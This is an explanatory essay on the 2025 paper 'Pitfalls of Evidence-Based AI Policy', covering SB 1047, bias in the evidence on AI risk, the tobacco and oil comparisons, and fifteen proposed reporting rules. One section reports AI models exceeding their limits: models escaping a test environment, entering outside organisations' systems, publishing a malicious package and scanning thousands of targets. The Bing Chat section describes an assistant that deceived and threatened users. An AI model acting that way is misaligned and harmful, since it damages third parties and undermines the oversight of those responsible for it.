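# "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy": the 2025 paper, its argument and what followed

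## What does the paper argue, and how did the people it criticises respond?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell ask how much evidence of harm a government should have before it regulates artificial intelligence. A number of politicians, investors and academics had already called for "evidence-based AI policy", the view that AI rules, especially costly and hard-to-reverse ones, should rest on strong evidence of risk. The three computer scientists, two of them at MIT and one at the Montreal institute Mila, think this approach can defeat its own purpose if it sets the standard of evidence too high. The companies that build AI systems hold much of the information needed to judge the risks, and they have little reason to release it unless a rule makes them. A government that wants the evidence before it makes any rules may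 therefore wait a long time. The three researchers propose fifteen rules and institutions meant to bring the information to light.

### Evidence and the cost of waiting for it

Evidence-based policy came to government from medicine. Health authorities prefer treatments that have done well in randomised controlled trials, where chance decides which patients get the treatment, and they have formal systems for grading how far to trust a result. Other parts of government can rarely run such trials. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, is first author of the two main academic statements in favour of evidence-based AI policy. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he points to economics, where a model's forecast can count as evidence even though what it predicts has not happened yet.

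Which of the two AI policy should resemble matters a good deal. If only observed harm counts as evidence, a legislator in 2024 had plenty of evidence on AI-assisted scams and faked intimate images, but very little on AI-assisted biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines evidence broadly to include prediction, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), as well as harms that have already occurred.

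Even if evidence is defined broadly, it accumulates slowly while the technology changes quickly. Yoshua Bengio and the other experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report call the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, the harm may happen first. Casper and Bommasani, who take different sides in this debate, both worked on that report.

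### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature faced the dilemma in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco senator Scott Wiener. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, ensure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol describing how the developer would test for "critical harm". The developer had to publish the protocol, without trade secrets and other sensitive parts, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. It barred them from punishing whistleblowing employees.

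Most of these duties concern how a developer works, but one clause barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a loosely supervised model doing what would be a crime if a human did it. The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exception is a test of marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. People who call for more evidence about AI very often mean evidence of marginal risk, and the bill already included a version of that idea.

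*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, warning that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

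The main complaint was about the bill's thresholds. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when doing something trivial.

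Casper and colleagues quote only two fragments of Newsom's message. One is his demand that a Californian approach be based on "empirical evidence and science". The other, about risk management "rooted in science and fact", described work that federal and state agencies were already doing, and the paper added the "[we need]" in front of it. In the rest of the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and openly disagreed with people who see no problem to solve. Casper and colleagues present him as objecting that the bill dealt with future risks nobody had yet observed, a description that fits another of the bill's opponents much better. Newsom mostly objected that the bill regulated models according to their size rather than the danger they posed.

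### The calls for evidence

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and criticised the bill for largely ignoring discrimination and misinformation, for which there was "ample evidence". Lofgren also objected that the bill tied developers' liability to standards and evaluations that did not exist yet, so a company could not be confident that it had complied. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, if they were held responsible for what strangers did with them. The *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which came from the bill's side four days later, disputed several of these claims.

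Casper and colleagues quote the "little scientific evidence" sentence from a joint letter that Lofgren and seven other Californian members of Congress sent to Newsom on 15 August. In a further letter on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that there was no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law", but they welcomed its public reporting requirements because these would reveal more about frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time) "and their true risks". They also supported the whistleblower rules. Two of the bill's best-known critics therefore supported the parts that would have produced evidence, but they opposed the bill as a whole, and the veto blocked those parts too. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework for AI risk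 should rest on "empirical data".

The paper also cites calls for evidence from people with quite different aims. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a December 2024 essay, which Casper and colleagues quote, that governments should leave existing regulation alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking), because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates.

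Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, called regulating discrimination by AI systems "a solution in search of a problem", citing a lack of "massive evidence". In her letter, Lofgren treated discrimination as the model case of a well-evidenced AI risk, while Helberg thought the evidence too thin to act on. Both followed the slogan in asking for evidence first, but this did not settle what to do about the same harm.

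The most careful version came from academics. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement by seventeen researchers dated five days before the veto of SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) started from the dispute over the bill and proposed a middle course between strong regulation and none. Their central claim was that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", though they did not define "highly committal". Their priorities included more research on a broad range of risks, more transparency from developers, and an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real-world misuse. They also thought a registry of capable models "might improve transparency".

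They closed by proposing four milestones for researchers and policymakers. The first two are a taxonomy of "risk vectors", the routes by which AI might do harm, and research on the marginal risk of AI along each of them. The third is a taxonomy of possible policies, and the last is a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about whether AI will ever help much with cyberattacks could still agree now on what a government should do if it does. A stricter form of this is known as an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that a specified safeguard must be in place once a model shows a specified capability.

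### The argument in four steps

Casper and colleagues do not oppose evidence. They use the sentence "Nope, I'm against evidence-based policy", in quotation marks, as a heading to show how awkward it is to argue with the slogan. They also warn readers against a one-dimensional view of the people they quote, who often disagree with each other. But a few pages later, they set a passage by Lofgren and others beside statements by a tobacco-era witness and a climate sceptic and invite the reader to guess which is which.

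1. The existing evidence on AI risk is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, harms without precedent have left no record, and the research community has close ties to industry.
2. A government that holds every rule to a high evidentiary standard will therefore neglect some risks systematically, because the research that would reveal them is the research that nobody does or publishes.
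3. Waiting does not repair this. As long as no rule obliges developers to test, record and report, they can keep what they know to themselves, so a delay in regulation is also a delay in the evidence.
4. The first rules should therefore produce evidence. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. It is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which covers how they do their work.

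Much of the argument depends on the claim that waiting keeps information hidden. If outside researchers, journalists and voluntary company reports would reveal most of what matters within a year or two, the skew in the evidence would shrink on its own and waiting would do little harm. If they would not, a high standard of evidence for every kind of rule becomes circular, because the government would need the evidence to pass the rule that would produce it.

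The last step narrows the disagreement more than the paper's title suggests. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence for highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying limits on what developers may do, and they think the rules they want now would impose little burden. The two positions are compatible in principle if a duty to register a model or report an incident is not "highly committal", which the 2024 statement leaves open. SB 1047 shows why this matters in practice. It combined reporting duties with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and an objection to one part was enough to defeat both.

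Casper and colleagues posted *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in February 2025, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published it in nearly the same words among its blog posts for that year. They presented a poster at the conference on 23 April. The poster's abstract describes an earlier version of the paper, with sixteen regulatory goals instead of fifteen and six jurisdictions instead of seven, because South Korea had not yet been added.

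### Two complaints about the 2024 statement, and the sequel

The paper's sharpest criticism is of the statement by the seventeen researchers. Its four milestones are easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", the paper argues, because nobody could tell when they had been met. The first milestone, for example, calls for a taxonomy of AI risks, but the AI Risk Repository, a public database that classifies the risks discussed in the literature, already existed when the statement came out. Casper and colleagues ask what would meet the milestone if the repository did not, and they worry that a goal nobody can ever declare met is a convenient excuse for delaying action.

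This criticism of the milestones seems right, because they have no dates and no test of completion. It is less fair to the statement as a whole, which also includes proposals for incident reporting, monitoring and testing for dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but add that the statement gives regulators no particular role in these measures. That is fairly accurate. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements would help in analysing risk, but left for further study who should have to disclose what to whom.

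The other complaint is about undisclosed financial ties. The 2024 statement lists only a university or research institute for each author. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen (Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang) also had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded firms such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had further affiliations and spoke only for themselves, but it didn't name the companies. Policymakers would surely want to know about such ties when someone advises caution in regulating, and the omission was a real lapse. It does not show that the advice was wrong, or that the authors gave it to benefit their firms.

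In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, published a longer article in the journal *Science*. They replaced the sentence about highly committal policy and a high evidentiary standard with a warning that others have at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They recall that the tobacco industry played up inconclusive studies and that fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change, and they cite "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" in the same passage. Bommasani also told Stanford HAI that in the past the desire for evidence "has been used to stymie governance".

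Eight of the article's twenty authors declare commercial ties, including part-time work at Meta and consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia. Li, Stoica, Liang and Dawn Song are among the eight. Song signed the 2024 statement, though Casper's group had not counted her among the five. The group thanks her in its acknowledgements.

Nobody involved has described all this as a surrender to the critics, and Bommasani does not mention the paper in the interview. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions, so the two sides were talking before the paper came out, and either could have influenced the other.

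Most of the *Science* article is about how policy can help produce evidence faster. It recommends that governments encourage developers to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders. Both the developers and the outsiders should publish who paid for the tests, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to report bad results. The article also recommends requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to governments, since journalists, academics and citizens are often the ones who discover harm. After release, governments should improve the monitoring of harm, using American incident reporting in cybersecurity as a model. The article also calls for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outside researchers who probe a model in good faith. At present, a researcher who tricks a model into misbehaving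 to measure how easily it can happen may break the company's terms of service and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

Two further proposals have less to do with developers. One is to strengthen society's defences where weaknesses are already well known, for instance by hardening software or monitoring suppliers of biological materials. The other is to build scientific consensus through international panels. The 2024 blueprint also reappears, now as a call for future work on if-then protocols that tie evidence to policy responses.

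### What still divides the two groups

By the summer of 2025, both groups wanted the law to make AI companies disclose more, and they also wanted outside testing, incident reporting and protection for researchers. They still weigh marginal risk differently. The *Science* authors see it as the way to find out which risks are new and where to intervene. Casper and colleagues reply, in a footnote, that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculation. Researchers can test whether a current chatbot helps a novice plan an attack more than a search engine does, but the result applies only to that chatbot, and a law also has to deal with later ones. The comparison is hard to fault as a research method, but it is a problem when Casado argues that regulation must wait for it to be completed, because it has to be repeated for each new model.

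They also disagree about compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Bommasani and colleagues saw "no solid evidence" behind the numbers in American and European rules, and the *Science* authors still warn against relying on computation or cost alone. Casper and colleagues accept that both are poor proxies for danger, but argue that the harm from a badly drawn threshold depends on the duty. It does real damage if it decides who may release a model, but if it decides who must register one, a company merely fills in an unnecessary form. This answers half of Newsom's objection, but he also argued that a small, specialised model could be dangerous. A duty that starts at a threshold will not provide information about the models below it.

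The *Science* paper says governments should "incentivize" testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it, both from the developer and from an independent third party. Both sides point out that the leading developers have already promised to assess their models. Casper and colleagues take these promises as evidence that a duty would be little burden to these companies. The *Science* paper treats them as a practice to build on, but it also cites press reports that developers hurrying to release models have been giving their testers less time, which would seem to favour a duty. The paper is willing to "require" disclosure. This combination is odd because a company that must publish its safety results, but need not produce any, can keep its disclosures short by testing less. Strong enough incentives might prevent that, but the paper does not specify any.

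## Is the evidence on AI risk biased, and does the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels hold?

The claim that the evidence on AI risk is skewed is really six claims, and some of them have much better support than others.

### What companies disclose

Casper and colleagues use Microsoft's Bing Chat as their example of selective disclosure. Microsoft released the AI assistant for browsing the web in February 2023. Users soon found that it could give angry or deceptive responses, and it threatened some of them. Nobody was harmed. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Publishing one would have helped other developers, but Microsoft had little to gain from it.

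The Foundation Model Transparency Index is better evidence about the industry than one embarrassing chatbot. It scores AI companies on 100 items of information they might publish, such as where they got their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, gave thirteen companies an average of about 41 points out of 100. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

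The score fell from 58 partly because the group rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, made several of them harder to meet, and scored some companies for the first time. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies tend to publish the results of risk tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions gets an inflated score. On many of these topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring any improvement. Their group includes Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who signed the 2024 statement that Casper's group criticised, so the two sides largely agree about this bias.

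A more serious episode went quite differently from Bing Chat. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). By 30 July, Anthropic had found and announced three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

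Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case and more detail. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth case, which dated from January. Staff found its records in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information.

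This is far more than Microsoft published about Bing Chat, so companies can disclose embarrassing things without much delay. But the circumstances were unusual. A competitor had disclosed first, and Anthropic had notified the organisations whose systems its models had entered, so the story would probably have come out anyway.

The January case fits the paper's account less well. Casper and colleagues describe companies that withhold what they know, but in this case the company did not know. The evidence was in its records for about seven months before anyone looked. A rule that only requires developers to report incidents they know about would not have revealed it sooner.

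### Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened

Researchers study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, and easy to check that the training has worked. Models trained in this way still describe different groups in subtly different terms, which is much harder to detect. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. Anyone who relied on those scores could mistake gains in capability for gains in safety.

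In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares laboratory studies of AI to those of mice, which often behave differently in the wild. But AI's benefits to society are about as hard to measure in a laboratory as its harms, so relying on laboratory studies makes the evidence poor but not necessarily too optimistic.

The paper's example of a harm without precedent is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Casper and colleagues write that these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But the warnings were evidence of danger that people gave less weight than the record of safe flights, so Challenger is a better example of ignored evidence than of missing evidence.

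Anthropic's incidents followed a similar pattern. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, the risk of a model breaking into strangers' computers without being asked was still hypothetical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the safety reports it publishes with its models. The California report defines evidence broadly enough to include test results, and under that definition there was some warning before July 2026 and much of this bias goes away.

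### Who does the research and who pays for it

White and Asian men who speak English dominate AI research, and most of the work comes from a handful of countries. Casper and colleagues worry that such a group will overlook harms to other people. Western discussions of fairness concentrate on race and gender, but in India, which has 22 official languages, a researcher would also have to consider caste, religion and region. Hiscott quotes a 2022 study of these factors, which found that software for judging the sentiment of a text gave different results depending on the caste, region or religion involved.

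In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every quality that each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers and efficiency in 84, but justice, autonomy and respect for persons came up in none. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need of society, and 98 did not mention any possible negative effects of the work.

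These numbers are striking but dated, since the newest papers in the sample appeared three years before ChatGPT. The sample also consists of the field's most cited papers, and many of those present technical work such as a faster learning algorithm, which leaves little room to discuss social consequences. The study gives a good picture of what the field admired at the time, but it does not show that the researchers who did study harms underestimated them.

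Birhane and colleagues also found that authors with a company affiliation appeared on 24% of the papers from 2008 and 2009, and on 55% of those from a decade later. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for corporate ties among professors. They searched for links between 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and fourteen large technology companies. They counted grants, awards, support during graduate study and any past job, including internships.

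| Faculty | With a link, among those whose funding history was known | With a link, among all |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 125 of 148 (84%) | 125 of 267 (47%) |
| Working on AI | 75 of 85 (88%) | 75 of 135 (56%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 32 of 33 (97%) | 32 of 49 (65%) |

Casper and colleagues summarise the study as showing ties for "the large majority" of academic computer scientists, and Hiscott repeats the 88% and the 97%. Neither mentions that the percentages leave out everyone whose website gave too little information. That was 119 people across all of computer science at the four universities, so the true share with ties there could be from 47% to 91%. All four are elite, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

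Even the lowest of these numbers is high. But a link does not show that anybody's findings changed, and an internship ten years ago is a weak reason to distrust a professor. Abdalla and Abdalla stress that they are not questioning anyone's integrity. They think researchers who depend on a company's money, or need its permission to study its systems, will drift towards questions the company likes. Their most direct evidence is a leaked instruction from Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone", though it was addressing its own employees.

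Selective disclosure is the best supported of the six biases. It is also the one a reporting rule could do most to reduce, since incident reports would not change, for example, the bias that comes from who goes into computer science.

### What the tobacco and oil companies knew

The paper also uses the historical comparison to suggest that an industry may ask for more evidence because it wants to delay regulation. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which covers the history of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries in some detail.

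By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Cigarette manufacturers accepted the link internally. That year they placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a research fund, later known as the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and that lawyers usually chose the projects. One line of research was on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

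The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. A year later, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The first federal regulation, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought stronger warnings, including a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal documents. In 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement that cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

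In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry trade association, that carbon dioxide in the air could rise 25% by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later modeled global warming with considerable accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, told a Petroleum Institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the danger and misleadingly cited prominent scientists.

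In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer still called the science on global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 1992 governments agreed the first UN climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions.

### How far the comparison holds

Casper and colleagues print the statements from 1965 and 1990 next to a passage from the 2024 joint letter by Lofgren and others about SB 1047. The letter said that the risks might justify the bill's precautions, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The three passages do sound alike with the subjects blacked out. However, the doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report, and Singer was writing more than twenty years after the oil industry received its first warning. No comparable body of research on AI and mass casualties existed in 2024, either in public or, as far as anyone has shown, inside the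 companies. The similar wording therefore doesn't show that Lofgren and the others were ignoring evidence.

The paper cites tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in all four the alarm was justified. A fair test would also include false alarms, where people were right to ask for evidence before acting. Without them, the comparison can't show how often a request for evidence is a delaying tactic.

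Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the demand delays regulation only when the government has to supply the proof. When regulators demand safety studies from the makers of medicines and pesticides, it holds back the company.

The comparison is strongest on private information. Tobacco and oil companies knew things about their products that regulators did not, and they gained from delays in regulation. AI developers also know more about their models than anyone outside, and many of the proposed rules would cost them money. The oil case is closer to AI's largest risks because the oil companies had forecasts of harm rather than a count of deaths.

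The tobacco companies' files became public only through lawsuits. Abdalla and Abdalla note that, when they wrote, no lawsuit had done the same for the technology companies, so they don't claim that these companies distort research on purpose. But an outsider in 1955 could not have proved that the tobacco companies were deceiving the public either, so the lack of proof today is not very reassuring.

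The comparison works least well for the public behaviour of AI companies, which often advertise the danger of their products, whereas tobacco companies denied it. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that companies talk up the risks so that governments will turn to them for guidance. That may be true of some companies, but this strategy differs from spreading doubt and would skew the evidence towards too much alarm.

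Not everyone who asks for more evidence wants to protect companies from scrutiny. For example, Sayash Kapoor, who rejects speculative estimates of catastrophe, co-authored the Transparency Index.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* includes a disclaimer that it is not equating the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco and oil companies. Its third case study, on computer security, involves no concealment. Computer scientists were writing about the poor security of operating systems by 1976. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of them. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but did not address the underlying design, and the flaws became much harder to remove as the network grew. This may be the most useful precedent for AI,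 because it shows that waiting can do harm even when no company has lied.

### What businesses cite when regulators ask

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tests one version of the suspicion about industry. US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. Scholars of regulation worry about "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage over everyone else by submitting so much technical material. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets (proposed rules or requests for information) about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared the different kinds of commenter while holding comment length constant.

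Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other group except private individuals. If they were using comments to overwhelm regulators with evidence, they should have cited more. In comments of equal length, trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were also not reliably more likely than other groups to cite their own work.

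Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do not look like a means of information capture. But they see a conflict between how little businesses cite and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Citing Casper's paper, they describe those calls as "a potential delay tactic".

The conclusion about capture follows fairly well from the data, although companies can also influence regulators through lobbying, the press and testimony. The remark about delay is closer to a guess, because the study did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the same ones that had called for evidence. Trade associations cited more than individual firms, so some companies may rely on their association to provide citations. A company that described its own test results without a reference would also score zero, and the study left out comments under two pages and any additional attachments.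 Tran and colleagues could not tell what commenters used their citations to argue, or whether the citations influenced a regulator. Still, a company that wants policy to rest on evidence might be expected to provide some when a government asks, and businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation.

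## How are disclosure and reporting rules supposed to produce evidence, and what speaks against them?

Casper and colleagues want the first AI laws to produce the missing evidence. Their proposal rests on the distinction between substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In their example from food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive because it stops some products from being sold. A requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation, because the manufacturer can sell the same biscuits as before but has to find out what is in them and tell the buyer.

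Not knowing whether AI is harmful can be a reason to delay limits on it, since they may cost a lot and achieve nothing, though Casper and colleagues do not consider this reason necessarily decisive. For process regulation, such as disclosure and reporting rules, they think "the exact opposite applies", so not knowing is a reason to regulate. In the same way, a government that does not know whether a food ingredient is harmful has a reason to hold off banning it, but not knowing what is in the food is the reason to require a label.

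The two are harder to separate than the example suggests. A law that requires an independent assessment before release is a rule about how to work, but if the assessment takes three months, it also keeps the product off the market for that long.

### The fifteen rules

The proposals fall into four groups, and most of them apply only to frontier systems.

| Group | Rule | Who would learn what |
|---|---|---|
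| Institutions | 1. A public institute that studies AI risks and tests systems | The government gains its own expertise, and developers learn which practices the institute recommends |
| Documentation | 2. Registration of frontier systems, released or not | The government learns which systems exist, including those in purely internal use |
| | 3. A description of intended uses and behaviour, with basic facts such as scale | Outsiders can tell a malfunction from a design choice |
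| | 4. Internal risk assessments | Developers have to look for dangers, and the government sees what they found |
| | 5. Independent risk assessments | The government can check the developer's account, and learns how much access the assessors had |
| | 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Readers learn which risks the developer takes seriously and what it does about them |
| | 7. Monitoring reports after release | Developers and the government learn how people really use the system |
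| | 8. An outline of security measures | The government learns how well the developer protects the model from theft |
| | 9. Computing resources, their providers and locations | The government learns who has the means to train a frontier system, and where |
| | 10. Any procedures for shutting a system down | The government learns whether the developer could stop a system that misbehaves |
| Accountability | 11. Access to the documents above, redacted for the public and complete for authorities | Journalists, researchers and competitors can examine each developer's practices |
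| | 12. Power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers | Judges and juries learn what other developers do about the same danger |
| Risk mitigation | 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Viewers and investigators learn where an image or text came from |
| | 14. Protection and incentives for whistleblowers | Authorities learn of violations that a company keeps quiet |
| | 15. Timely reports of substantial incidents | Authorities learn what went wrong while they can still respond |

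Some of these duties are lighter than they sound. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Rule 10 only requires them to document whether they have a procedure for doing so, so a developer without one could comply by saying it has none. Any pressure to create one would have to come from the people who read that documentation.

Rule 11 makes "all of the above" documentation public, but incident reports come later in the list, so read literally, the rules would let a government keep those reports to itself. This is probably an oversight, since the paper criticises Microsoft for never publishing a report on Bing Chat's behaviour.

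### What a report is worth

A calculation shows why ignorance can be a reason to oppose a restriction but support a reporting requirement. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper.

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cost society 100 if it is. A restriction would cost 20 and prevent the harm completely. Without further information, the government faces a certain cost of 20 if it restricts and an expected cost of 10 if it doesn't, so on these numbers the people who advise against the restriction are right.

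Now add a reporting rule that costs 1. If the danger is real, the reports reveal it in time with probability *d*, and they never raise a false alarm. The government restricts only if the reports reveal the danger. The expected cost is then

1 + 0.1 × [20*d* + 100(1 − *d*)] = 11 − 8*d*.

With *d* at 0.8, this comes to 4.6, less than half the expected cost of doing nothing. The break-even point is *d* = 0.125, at which the reports would miss a real danger seven times out of eight.

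All of this assumes that the government is allowed to act on the reports. If the law lets it act only on observed harm, the reports change nothing and the expected cost rises to 11. The broad definition of evidence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would avoid that outcome.

False alarms make the problem harder. Suppose *d* is still 0.8, but the reports also raise an alarm in 30% of the cases where there is no danger. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is now 23%. The restriction is worth its cost at anything above 20%, so the government should act, but the false alarms are so expensive that the reports only just break even. A government that acted only when a danger was more likely than not would ignore the alarm, and would have saved money by not requiring reports. Reporting rules therefore give the government more information, but it still has to decide how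 much evidence is enough.

### The 7D effect and the Ford Pinto

Casper and colleagues also expect reporting rules to change what companies do before any government acts on the reports. They call this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or 7D effect. "Discoverable" means the other side in a lawsuit can demand the documents.

The proposed mechanism begins with a law that requires developers to record the dangers they find and the precautions they take. Regulators read the full records, and the public reads a redacted version. If someone is later harmed and sues, the court can compare the developer's records with those of its competitors. A developer that recorded a danger and ignored it, or did much less about it than others, would have a weak defence. The developer knows this in advance, so it takes the precaution. Its competitors then look careless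 by comparison, which gives them a reason to improve too.

Without such a law, the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from putting possible risks in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide from the legal information site FindLaw, which describes how an engineer's well-meant email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises".

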